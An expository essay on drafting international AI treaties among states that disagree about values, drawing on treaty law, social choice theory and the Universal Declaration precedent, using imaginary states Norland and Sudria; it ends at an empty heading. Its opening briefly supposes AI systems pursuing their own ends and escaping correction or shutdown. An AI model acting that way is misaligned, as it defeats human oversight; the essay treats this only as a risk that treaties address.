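# Can an international AI agreement be written without first agreeing which outcomes are good?

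## The question, and the ways a treaty can speak about outcomes

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments that states make to one another about how they and the companies under their authority will build and use AI systems. Several researchers have proposed agreements that would limit the most capable systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects more powerful AI to bring large gains and large risks, including human extinction. States may agree on much of that and still disagree about what the gains should be used for. They want different trajectories, which are the courses that AI development and the world it shapes could follow over years or decades. How much of that disagreement must they settle before they can write a treaty?

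Officials in two imaginary countries, Norland and Sudria, fear that AI systems will come to pursue their own ends and that nobody will be able to correct them or switch them off. But they disagree about what should happen if the systems stay under control. Norland wants each citizen to command powerful AI without state interference, while Sudria wants public institutions to hold the powerful systems and run them for a common plan. Sudria's ministers think Norland's future would slowly dissolve society, and Norland's ministers think Sudria's would be tyranny, even if it provided good hospitals. Neither government will sign a treaty that names the other's preferred future as the goal.

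Two governments that disagree about which outcomes are good might still sign a treaty. They could prohibit a disaster they both fear, or limit the technology without saying what future they want. They could also agree to meet again in three years, or choose appealing wording that each government interprets differently.

The disaster they have in mind usually involves artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. They would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to produce a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a FLOP threshold is a legal limit on that number. Such a limit would not stop progress because, as Finke points out, developers would go on improving their data and algorithms.

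### The parts of a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. The Convention's entry in LegaCarta's database of trade treaties describes it as a codification of customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice. Its main rules therefore also apply to states that have not joined it.

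A treaty normally opens with a preamble, where the parties give their reasons in clauses that begin with words like "Recognizing" or "Determined". The preamble rarely creates a duty by itself. The duties are in the numbered articles that follow, and Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every party to perform them in good faith.

Lawyers also speak of a treaty's "object and purpose", roughly what the treaty is for. Often no single article contains it, so the reader has to work it out. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* reproduces the method recommended by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The interpreter starts from the treaty's terms in their context, "in particular the title and the preamble", and may then turn to the drafting history, the circumstances in which the states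 concluded the treaty and, where appropriate, their later practice.

Amendment rules govern how parties change a treaty's text. The United Nations convention lets parties write their own. If they write none, every party may join in negotiating a change, and the change does not bind a party that refuses it. *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment, describes another approach, used in the whaling convention of 1946. That convention puts its catch limits in a separate Schedule, which a commission of the member states can amend by a three-fourths majority. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment until it withdraws its objection.

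The last part is withdrawal. Where a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave, with at least twelve months' notice, only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 also allows withdrawal in narrow cases, after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke finds it hard to anticipate which events would qualify for AI, but names one likely scenario, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. Twelve months' notice may be too long in that case. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period.

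### Why a preamble matters

Even if a treaty's duties sit in its articles, the preamble can affect how those duties are interpreted. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty's terms in good faith, by their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, and it expressly includes the preamble in that context. Norland and Sudria therefore cannot safely assume that the favourite phrases they each add to the preamble will have no effect.

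Suppose the two governments agree that "no Party shall deploy dangerous AI systems". What counts as "dangerous" under that wording could depend on the preamble. If the preamble names individual liberty, a system that tracks every citizen is a good candidate, but if it names social harmony, a chatbot that helps people organise protests may be a better one.

Something close to this happened in trade law, in the World Trade Organization's *US – Shrimp* case, which arose from an American import ban meant to protect sea turtles (WTO, 2020). An old trade rule allowed exceptions for conserving "exhaustible natural resources". That wording was some fifty years old, and it was debatable whether it covered living things. In 1994 negotiators left the exception unchanged but replaced the phrase "full use of the resources of the world" in the original trade agreement's preamble with optimal use in accordance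 with sustainable development. The WTO's Appellate Body relied on the new preamble, together with wider international concern for conservation, to hold that the exception covered living resources. It wrote that the preamble gives "colour, texture and shading" to the members' rights and obligations.

The same digest also records limits on a preamble's influence. In *China – Raw Materials*, the question was whether a list of exceptions applied to China's promise to end certain export duties. The Appellate Body found that none of the preamble's objectives, which range from higher living standards to environmental protection, gave specific guidance, and nor did the balance between them. It decided against China on the wording of the promise. In *China – Rare Earths*, a panel accepted that sustainable development bears on how to read the conservation exception, but did not accept that a state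 may invoke it to escape the exception's requirements. On this record, a preamble has the most influence where a duty contains an open word, and little where the wording is precise.

A preamble can also include two purposes that conflict. The whaling convention's preamble refers to both the conservation of whale stocks and the orderly development of the whaling industry. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over an Antarctic programme that killed whales under an exception for scientific research. Australia emphasized conservation and asked for a narrow reading of the exception, while Japan emphasized sustainable exploitation and the freedom of states to hunt whales. The court held that the preamble and the convention's other provisions justified neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of the exception.

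The judges then decided the case without ranking the two purposes. The International Court of Justice observed that states hold divergent views on whaling policy and that it was not the Court's task to settle them. It asked only whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated research objectives. It found, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's permits fell outside the exception. The judges could avoid ranking the purposes because the exception's wording, "for purposes of scientific research", contained a test they could apply. A clause about "beneficial AI" would give a court much less guidance.

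A treaty's purpose also matters outside the courtroom. Under the United Nations convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty, must be compatible with that object and purpose. Violating a provision essential to the object and purpose is a "material breach", which can entitle the other parties to suspend the treaty. Suppose Norland keeps to a compute limit but breaks another article by not sharing its medical AI. That article is secondary if the treaty exists to prevent catastrophe, but if the treaty exists to spread the benefits of AI, Sudria may have grounds to stop complying altogether.

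### Five kinds of text

Negotiators have several ways to write about the future, or to avoid writing about it. The sample clauses below are invented.

| Kind of text | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Text that names values | "Each Party shall ensure that AI systems within its jurisdiction respect human dignity, personal autonomy and democratic institutions." |
| Text that names a good direction | "The Parties shall guide the development of AI toward a world in which every people can flourish in its own way." |
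| Minimal text | "The Parties shall prevent AI from causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control." |
| Outcome-neutral text | "No Party shall permit a training run that uses more than 10²⁵ operations." |
| Procedural text | "Three years after entry into force, the Parties shall decide by a two-thirds vote whether to raise the limit." |

Treaty text that names values sets standards that conduct must meet from the first day. Sudria might refuse the sample clause, or sign it and mean something else by "democratic". The text can instead name a good direction for the trajectory, in terms broad enough to accommodate both governments, but somebody will later have to judge whether a particular policy leads that way.

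A minimal text names only outcomes that every party rejects. Norland and Sudria can both sign the sample clause without stating which future they prefer. The clause does not settle how much risk of extinction they will tolerate or what each will give up to reduce it, and their ideas of a good future may well affect those decisions.

An outcome-neutral text states duties as observable acts or quantities. An inspector could use chip records to check compliance with the sample clause without any view on which outcomes are good. Negotiators still have to choose the number, and they may have different reasons for choosing it. Finke makes this point about AI limits generally, noting that parties may agree on a limit without agreeing on the reason for it. One party may fear AI systems that act on their own, while another fears engineered pandemics, military instability or unemployment. These differences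 need not cause a dispute as long as the limit stays the same.

Procedural text sets out who will decide, how and when, but leaves the content of the decision open. The outcome then depends heavily on the voting rule. With two parties, a two-thirds requirement gives each a veto, and the old limit stays in force if they disagree.

Actual treaties mix these kinds. The whaling convention has purposes in its preamble, a commercial catch limit of zero in its Schedule, and a voting rule for changing the Schedule.

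Any of the five can also contain constructive ambiguity, wording that diplomats leave vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can all sign. "Human control" could be such wording. Norland may take it to mean control by the person using the system, and Sudria control by the state. Whoever interprets the text then has to deal with the disagreement. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets interpreters consult the drafting history when a meaning remains ambiguous, but the history may show only that the negotiators knew they disagreed. Translation can hide a similar disagreement. If two equally authoritative language versions differ and the ordinary rules of interpretation do not remove the difference, interpreters must adopt the meaning that best reconciles them under Article 33, again considering the treaty's object and purpose.

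### Four kinds of disagreement

When Sudria's delegate rejects a proposed compute limit, the refusal could come from any of four sources, which people often confuse with one another.

The delegate may be protecting an interest. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Sudria had the same lead over Norland, a cap would stop Sudria from advancing while Norland caught up. Both governments might accept that the cap makes the world safer and still disagree about who should bear the burden. Money, access to chips or a slower timetable could resolve that disagreement.

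The disagreement may instead be about facts. Norland's scientists believe that a model trained at the proposed limit would have a one in ten chance of escaping control, while Sudria's believe the chance is one in a thousand. If the two governments accepted the same estimate, they would vote the same way. Better tests could in principle bring their estimates closer, although the evidence may arrive late.

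Neither the payment nor the evidence settles a disagreement over values. Gardels's *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* contrasts an early OpenAI mission statement, which called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", with a Chinese regulator's requirement that AI-generated content "embody core socialist values". The comparison is rough, as Gardels partly acknowledges when he mentions the risk of essentialism, and it sets a company's mission statement beside a government's rule. But two states that held these ideals could agree on every forecast about AI and still want different systems.

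Values and facts are easy to confuse in practice. Finke considers a council of experts that would judge whether AI had become safe enough to loosen a limit, and notes that a government might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council. The experts can estimate how likely each harm is, but how many lost jobs to accept for a given reduction in the risk of rogue AI is a value judgment that expertise in AI cannot settle.

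In the fourth case, a party's own values do not settle the comparison. Sudria's cabinet might face a choice between two futures, with the forecasts agreed and no foreign interest at stake. In one, AI cures most diseases within a generation, and citizens leave nearly all public decisions to machines that decide well. In the other, people go on governing themselves, clumsily, and the cures take a century. The ministers care about both health and self-government, and they consider neither future better, nor the two equally good. Philosophers call such options incomparable. More data or a concession from Norland would not help the ministers decide, so a negotiator who presses Sudria to say which future it prefers is asking for a ranking it does not have.

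## What parties with incomparable values can agree on: a worked model

Sudria's cabinet could not rank a future in which cures come early and machines govern against one in which cures come slowly and people govern themselves. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to answer the objection that the ministers might find the two futures equally good without noticing.

### When neither option is better

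Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, described a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a higher salary, would make it the better choice. It does not seem to, so the two careers were not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of this argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the "small improvement argument". Option A is neither better nor worse than option B, and A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A. If A+ is not better than B, then A and B are not equally good.

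Suppose the cures in the machine-governed future arrive one year earlier. All of Sudria's ministers prefer that to the original version, but they still do not prefer it to self-government. If they had found the two original futures equally good, the extra year would have made them prefer the machine-governed one.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Chang thinks it leaves room for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.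 Critics of this "chaining argument" suspect that it resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make a difference, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap.

 

Several other philosophers think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some people are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and for some in between, even counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. On this view it is neither true nor false that one of Sudria's futures is better. The philosopher John Broome argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot exist together, and that since nobody can deny vagueness, we must reject incomparability. His argument rests on a contested principle to which other philosophers have published many counterexamples. A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so there is no need to add incomparability,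 a more mysterious relation. Others think the ministers only lack knowledge, and could rank the two futures if they had enough of it.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Many of them reserve "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation, which would exclude options on a par. A treaty negotiator can ignore this distinction. The model below requires only that Sudria's delegate has no ranking of the two futures, which is true on either account.

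### The common ranking

Suppose each government has a partial order over the possible outcomes. A government may leave some pairs unranked, but if it ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z. The common ranking is the intersection of these orders, meaning the pairs that every government ranks the same way. The economist Amartya Sen used such intersections in his work on inequality.

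Norland and Sudria consider four outcomes: humans lose control of AI, the two countries develop it under a shared cap, they race without limits, or they build it in a joint project. Norland cares about safety and growth, Sudria about safety and sovereignty, and each scores the outcomes from 0 to 3.

| Outcome | Norland (safety, growth) | Sudria (safety, sovereignty) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
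| Capped development | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Open race | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Joint project | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

Neither government has a rate at which it would trade one of its two criteria for the other. Each ranks one outcome above another only if the first is no worse on either criterion and better on at least one.

Four outcomes make six pairs. Both governments rank loss of control below each of the other three outcomes, so they agree on three pairs. Norland ranks none of the remaining three, because in each pair the safer outcome brings less growth. Sudria ranks one of them, placing capped development above the joint project because it is better for both safety and sovereignty. The common ranking therefore contains only the three pairs that include loss of control.

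On safety, both governments rank the cap first, then the joint project, then the race. This doesn't settle their overall rankings, because each has a second concern that it will not trade against safety at a fixed rate. They never rank a pair of options in opposite orders, but their common ranking is short because it omits any pair that either government leaves unranked.

The model ignores Sudria's preference for the cap over the joint project, even though Norland has no opposing view. Letting the only party with a preference decide would work in this example, but as a general rule it can produce a cycle. Suppose one party ranks only w above x and y above z, while another ranks only x above y and z above w. They never contradict each other, yet their combined rankings run from w to x to y to z and back to w.

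A better way to add pairs to the common ranking is to change the options. If negotiators redesign the cap so that its growth score for Norland rises from 1 to 2, Norland scores the cap (3, 2) and the joint project (2, 2). Both governments then prefer the cap to the joint project, and the common ranking has four pairs. The open race is still unranked against either option.

When a government's values leave two options unranked, it can use Sen's rule that a choice is justified if no available option is better. Applied to the common ranking in the table, this rule excludes only loss of control.

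The rule has a known danger when choices come in sequence. Suppose the governments start with the cap and later amend the treaty to allow an open race. Neither ranks the race below the cap, so both may consent. Some years later, they replace the race with a weaker cap, which Norland scores (2.9, 0.9) and Sudria (2.9, 1.9). Neither ranks that below the race, so both may consent again. Two permissible steps have left them with a cap that each considers worse than the original. Broome's response is that choosing the race over the first cap already meant choosing it over any worse cap. A government can still change its mind, but only by repudiating its earlier decision. Foreign ministries would therefore have to keep track of past decisions for years, even though the officials who negotiate the second amendment may never have met those who negotiated the first.

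### More parties, fewer shared rankings

The common ranking covers fewer pairs as more parties join. Suppose n parties each have a complete ranking without ties, drawn at random and independently of the others. For any pair, each party prefers the first option with probability one half, so all n prefer it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The same is true of the second option, so they agree on the pair with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. This probability is a half for two parties, a quarter for three and about 0.2% for ten.

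Two parties with random rankings would thus agree on three of the six pairs on average, as many as Norland and Sudria do. But the three pairs Norland and Sudria agree on all involve the same disaster, whereas random agreement could fall on any of the six.

Real values are less scattered than this model assumes because people share needs, histories and arguments. Voting researchers make a similar assumption, called an "impartial culture", that every combination of rankings is equally likely. Under that assumption, a large electorate will probably have cyclic majorities, where most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* says that even small systematic departures from the assumption can make these cycles much rarer. Discussion may also help by leading people to see the options along a shared dimension. Experiments that recorded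 citizens' preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with this, but the evidence is still limited.

Unanimity is much more likely when the parties tend to prefer the same option. If each of ten parties independently has a 90% chance of preferring the first option, they all agree on it about 35% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, they all agree about 90% of the time. But with 193 parties, the number of UN member states, even a 99% chance for each produces unanimity only about 14% of the time. A treaty that needs every state's agreement can therefore rely only on judgments that almost no state rejects.

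### Agreeing on the worst outcome does not settle policy

Avoiding loss of control looks like one of those judgments. But governments usually have to choose between policies that carry different risks of catastrophe, and a shared ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine how much risk to take.

Let G be the value that a government places on successful AI development, S the value of a freeze and X the value of catastrophe. Development ends in catastrophe with probability p and otherwise succeeds. Its expected value is (1 − p)G + pX. The government accepts development if this is at least S, which rearranges to:

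p ≤ (G − S) / (G − X)

Norland gives success 100, a freeze 50 and catastrophe −900, so its threshold is 50/1000, or 5%. Sudria gives them 100, 0 and −100, so its threshold is 100/200, or 50%. Both governments rank the three outcomes in the same order, but Sudria accepts ten times as much risk as Norland.

A government's threshold depends on where it places the freeze between catastrophe and success. Norland places it 95% of the way up, so it has little to gain by gambling, while Sudria places it halfway. Each government may stretch or shift its own scale without changing its threshold, so these numbers do not mean that Norland would suffer nine times as much in a catastrophe. A government that wanted to give avoiding catastrophe near-absolute priority could set X at minus one million, and with Norland's other values its threshold would fall to about 0.005%.

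The formula leaves out any risk from the freeze itself. If the freeze carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, perhaps because of secret projects, its expected value to Norland would drop from 50 to 40.5, and Norland's threshold would rise to about 6%.

Incomparability enters the model when Norland's ministers cannot say exactly how good a frozen world would be, because they cannot precisely weigh lost cures against preserved ways of life. They can place its value, S, only between 20 and 60. Their threshold is 4% if S is 60 and 8% if S is 20. Between 4% and 8%, Norland has no settled preference.

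| Chance of catastrophe | Norland | Sudria | Shared preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Develop | Develop | Develop |
| 4% to 8% | None | Develop | None |
| 8% to 50% | Freeze | Develop | None |
| Above 50% | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze |

Better forecasts help only if they put the risk below 4% or above 50%. Suppose the two governments' scientists all agree on a 10% risk. Norland then wants a freeze and Sudria wants to develop, even though they no longer disagree about the facts.

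If each party has a veto, the treaty's default rule determines the outcome. With the same values and the same forecast, development continues if the treaty permits it until the parties agree to stop it, and remains frozen if the treaty forbids it until they agree to allow it.

A neutral voting rule cannot avoid this when there are only two parties. Suppose the rule treats both parties alike and both policies alike, and each party votes for a different policy. If the parties swap votes, the result must stay the same, because it doesn't depend on who cast which vote. But the swap also reverses which policy each vote supports, so the result must reverse. Only a tie meets both conditions. Something outside the vote has to break the tie, and a default does so by favouring one policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that favouring one option is sometimes justifiable, as with the presumption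 of innocence in a jury trial. The governments would need a similar argument for their default, and they are likely to disagree about risk again when making it.

### What the theorems assume

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, gives reasons to think that the difficulty extends beyond this example's particular numbers and rule.

Its best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's. He looked for a rule that takes each party's ranking of three or more options and produces a ranking for the group, subject to five conditions:

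- The rule works for any combination of complete, transitive individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is also complete and transitive.
- If every party strictly prefers x to y, so does the group. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the parties rank x and y.
- No single party's strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting, for example, fails the second. Suppose Norland ranks the cap first, then the race, then the joint project. Sudria ranks the race first, then the joint project, then the cap. A third country, Westmark, ranks the joint project first, then the cap, then the race. Two of the three countries prefer the cap to the race, two prefer the race to the joint project, and two prefer the joint project to the cap.

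A treaty does not need a complete ranking of every possible future, so it is natural to relax the second condition. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept transitivity but allowed the group to leave pairs unranked. He found that some set of parties then forms an oligarchy. When all its members strictly prefer x to y, so does the group, and when two members have opposite strict preferences, the group leaves the pair unranked. If the rule must also treat all parties alike, the oligarchy includes every party. With a slightly stronger Pareto principle, the only rule left is the common ranking.

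This result supports the model, but Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading authority widely and having a complete ranking. A dictator leaves almost nothing unranked, while a rule that includes everyone can't rank the options they disagree about. Weymark also assumes that each party has a complete ranking of its own, which Norland and Sudria do not.

Recording each dispute as a tie instead of a gap can produce conflicting rankings. Suppose Norland ranks an improved cap first, the original cap second and the race third, while Sudria ranks the race first, the improved cap second and the original cap third. The group would then rank the race equal to each cap, although both countries prefer the improved cap to the original. The small-improvement argument involves the same pattern, but here it arises in a group whose members each have a complete ranking.

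Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lets the parties' own preferences be incomplete. He represents each party by a set of utility functions, numerical scales consistent with its values. Norland's range of 20 to 60 for the freeze is a simple example of such a set. A party prefers one option to another only if every function in its set gives the first a higher value.

Danan starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society both judge risky options by expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Danan shows that once preferences are incomplete, no general rule for combining them can satisfy all five of these conditions: (1) the group is indifferent between two options when every party is; (2) the group's ranking of two options depends only on the parties' utilities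 for those two; (3) the group's ranking is complete; (4) mixing both options with the same third gamble does not change their order; and (5) the group does not treat all options as equally good.

The proof widens each party's range of uncertainty to make it symmetric. If the cap is anywhere from 1 point worse than the race to 3 points better on Norland's scales, the widened range runs from 3 points worse to 3 points better. The cap and the race then look alike from the group's standpoint, so a complete ranking must tie them. The other conditions imply that any ranking that holds for the wide ranges also holds for narrower ranges inside them, so the tie applies to the original case too. The same steps work for any pair of options, so the group must be indifferent between all of them.

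An earlier paper, *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015), is more encouraging. It shows that a generalized form of utilitarian aggregation remains possible, with society using a set of weighted sums instead of one. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the 2015 theorem concerns one fixed collection of preferences, while the impossibility result concerns a rule that must work for every possible collection. A treaty meant to outlast several governments is closer to the second case.

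If the group gives up completeness, Danan's conditions lead it to rank a pair only when every weighted sum in a set gives the same order. If the set includes every possible weighting, the group ranks a pair only when all the parties rank it the same way, which is the common ranking again. Using fewer weightings lets the group rank more pairs, but someone then has to decide how much each party's interests may count.

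His other suggestion is a two-stage process. The group first uses its coherent but incomplete ranking. Where that gives no answer, it falls back on a complete rule that judges each option by the least favourable of the admissible assessments. If every weighting is allowed, this means judging each policy by the party that scores it lowest. In the risk example, using raw scores, Norland gives development its lowest score, 100 − 1000p, and Sudria gives the freeze its lowest score, 0, so the rule accepts development up to a 10% risk. If we rescale both parties' scores so that catastrophe is 0 and success is 100, the freeze scores 92 to 96 for Norland and 50 for Sudria. The rule then accepts a risk of up to 50%, although neither party's preferences have changed. The answer depends on how someone aligns the two scales, which is a judgment about whose losses are larger.

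Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, reach a similar conclusion about measuring well-being. They show that any procedure that turns incomplete preferences into complete, usable rankings must resolve the incomparability substantively. A fallback clause in a treaty would do the same, even if its drafters called it technical.

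Even using sets of utility functions involves a disputed choice. Suppose the results of two policies depend on a coin toss. The first policy brings a slightly improved machine-governed future on heads and a slightly improved self-governing one on tails. The second brings the ordinary self-governing future on heads and the ordinary machine-governed one on tails. Every utility function in Sudria's set gives the first policy a higher expected value. But however the coin lands, Sudria does not consider the first policy's result better than the second's. The philosopher Caspar Hare thinks one should choose the first policy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus.

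### Unanimity for opposed reasons

All these results give weight to unanimous preference. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that it sometimes deserves no weight. Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious because the two groups hold opposite values and opposite beliefs, which offset each other to produce the same preference.

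A compute cap could attract the same kind of support. Suppose either citizens or the state will end up controlling powerful AI. Norland values citizen control at 1 and state control at 0, while Sudria's values are the reverse. Norland believes the chance of citizen control is 80% with a cap and 20% without one. Sudria believes these are the chances of state control. Each government expects a value of 0.8 with the cap and 0.2 without it, so both sign.

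Norland and Sudria would not both want the cap if they shared a forecast of this kind. If they agreed that the cap made citizen control more likely, Sudria would oppose it, and if they agreed that it made citizen control less likely, Norland would. Research that led them to agree would therefore turn one signatory against the treaty.

This differs from a case Finke describes, where one party supports a limit from fear of rogue AI and another from fear of engineered pandemics. These parties also have different reasons, but both could accept a forecast in which each danger is serious and the limit reduces both. Mongin's own standard is stricter. In the version he considers, unanimity counts only if the parties agree on both the probability rankings and the value rankings behind it. For a treaty, it may be more useful to ask whether any shared forecast would support the agreement, since that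 indicates whether the agreement could survive new evidence.

Mongin then shows that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and very few white ones, and neither sees the other's draw. Both must say whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. A person who drew white assumes the other drew black and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", anyone who hears both answers, including the two themselves, can infer that both drew white and the total is even. Governments with secret records of AI incidents are in a similar position. Each may think its own incident is exceptional, so their unanimous reassurance could be a sign of trouble. They would do better to exchange records before they compare forecasts.

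One response is to count agreement only when the preferences behind it hold despite imprecise beliefs. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) adapts the Pareto principle in this way. In the risk example, if both governments put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 3%, each prefers development throughout the range. If they put it between 3% and 10%, Norland does not prefer development throughout the range, so the agreement no longer counts. However, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) contains an impossibility result for incomplete preferences that holds even when everyone starts from the same set of beliefs.

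### Bargaining over interests

A diplomat might find all this beside the point. States bargain over security, money and chips rather than ranking futures on behalf of humanity, and they sign when a deal serves them better than no deal.

The objection is partly right. Mongin himself separates what people prefer from what they decide. Voters can, for strategic reasons, unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them rank last, and the election is still legitimate. A treaty likewise binds states because they consented to it, and no theorem about collective rankings shows that they cannot consent.

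Bargaining can also produce agreements that the common ranking does not support. If the default is an open race, the cap is not above it in the common ranking. But neither government ranks the cap below the race, so Sen's rule permits both to sign. It also permits both to refuse, and their values give them no reason to choose one over the other. Skilful diplomacy, a deadline or pressure from an ally could determine whether they sign.

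Still, each government needs its values to judge whether a deal is good. Norland's acceptable risk lies somewhere between 4% and 8%, and a tough counterpart could push it to 8% without ever asking it to accept something it clearly considers worse. Interests also depend partly on values. Sudria treats sovereignty as an interest because it cares about who governs, and a government with other ideals might gladly trade some sovereignty for growth.

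Payments help when a party is willing to trade what it values for money, but people refuse to trade some goods this way. Raz gives the example of someone offered money to leave a spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on social convention. Even so, if Sudria's voters regard self-government in the same way, the convention may be enough to stop a negotiator from winning their agreement with payments.

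The default also matters in bargaining, because it determines which government has to make the offer. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, Norland must persuade Sudria to stop development if it is permitted until both governments agree to stop, while Sudria must persuade Norland to allow development if it is forbidden until both agree to allow it.

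## Three earlier agreements that left the dispute over ends open

Governments have made agreements before without settling which ends they should serve. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) lists rights but hardly explains where they come from. The Antarctic Treaty (1959) regulates a continent without deciding who owns it, and the climate convention (1992) aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but doesn't define the word. Norland and Sudria could imitate any of these agreements, so they would want to know what happened when someone later needed an answer to the question it had left open.

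### Rights without a shared justification

In 1946 the United Nations created a Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, to draft an international bill of rights. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, hoped to clarify the bill's philosophical basis, and in the spring of 1947 it sent a questionnaire to thinkers around the world. Havet (1947), in *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, told Roosevelt that UNESCO had written to about 150 philosophers and received about 70 replies. In The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale, who later worked through the archives, counts around 60 replies.

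The replies disagreed about more than foundations. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote that declarations of rights rest on a theory that critics had already destroyed. Herbert Read, a British poet and art historian, thought it futile to discuss human rights until someone had done something about human aggression. Others declined to take part. Goodale's *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* quotes Morris Ernst, a cofounder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over.

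Most of the commission's members had apparently not known about UNESCO's survey, and in December 1947 the commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the resulting report or use it in drafting. The diplomats therefore wrote the Declaration without an agreed philosophy behind it. Since the late 1990s, some scholars have cited the survey as proof that the principles of human rights exist in every culture. Goodale finds that implausible, and about sixty replies from people UNESCO had picked could hardly have proved it.

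The best-known account of the agreement comes from Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's 1949 volume of replies. He retold a story about a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain thought this was possible because people can reach the same practical conclusions from different premises. A Christian and a rationalist may each defend free speech with arguments that the other rejects. Gardner explains in *Nature and Rights* that Maritain still believed human rights had one correct foundation, natural law, and that people could recognise the rights by inclination even if they denied the foundation.

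On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, so even the list of rights did not win every state's consent. Saudi Arabia, which objected to the freedom to change one's religion, abstained, as did South Africa, which was then building apartheid. The Soviet Union and five other communist states also abstained, complaining among other things that the text paid too little attention to the sovereignty and duties of the state. Abstaining had little consequence because the Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, and by itself created no binding duties. Abstention would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement if one of the abstaining states owned a tenth of the world's advanced chips.

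The Declaration fixed thirty articles but left open their justification and order of priority. Gardner argues that this gap is more serious than Maritain allowed, because a right is an abstract principle, not a practical conclusion. A ban on medical experiments on unwilling subjects is fairly easy to apply, but the Declaration instead prohibits "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", which people could cite against sleep deprivation in interrogations, tear gas or the spanking of a child. Rights can also conflict. Article 26 requires education to promote tolerance between nations, races and religions, but it also gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education, and some will choose an intolerant one. Gardner thinks nobody can decide such a case without a view of what human beings are and what is good for them. She quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who called agreement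 without a shared foundation "a consensus of moral platitudes".

The Declaration has no court of its own, so governments, regional courts and the committees that monitor later treaties have interpreted it. States disagreed about priorities again as soon as they tried to turn the list into binding law. They could not agree on a single treaty, so in 1966 they adopted two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, while China has signed both but ratified only the second. In the 1990s the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan renewed the dispute in another form, arguing that the extent of rights depends on each people's history. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, dismissed this as a sophisticated excuse for authoritarian rule.

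### Agreement without a theory

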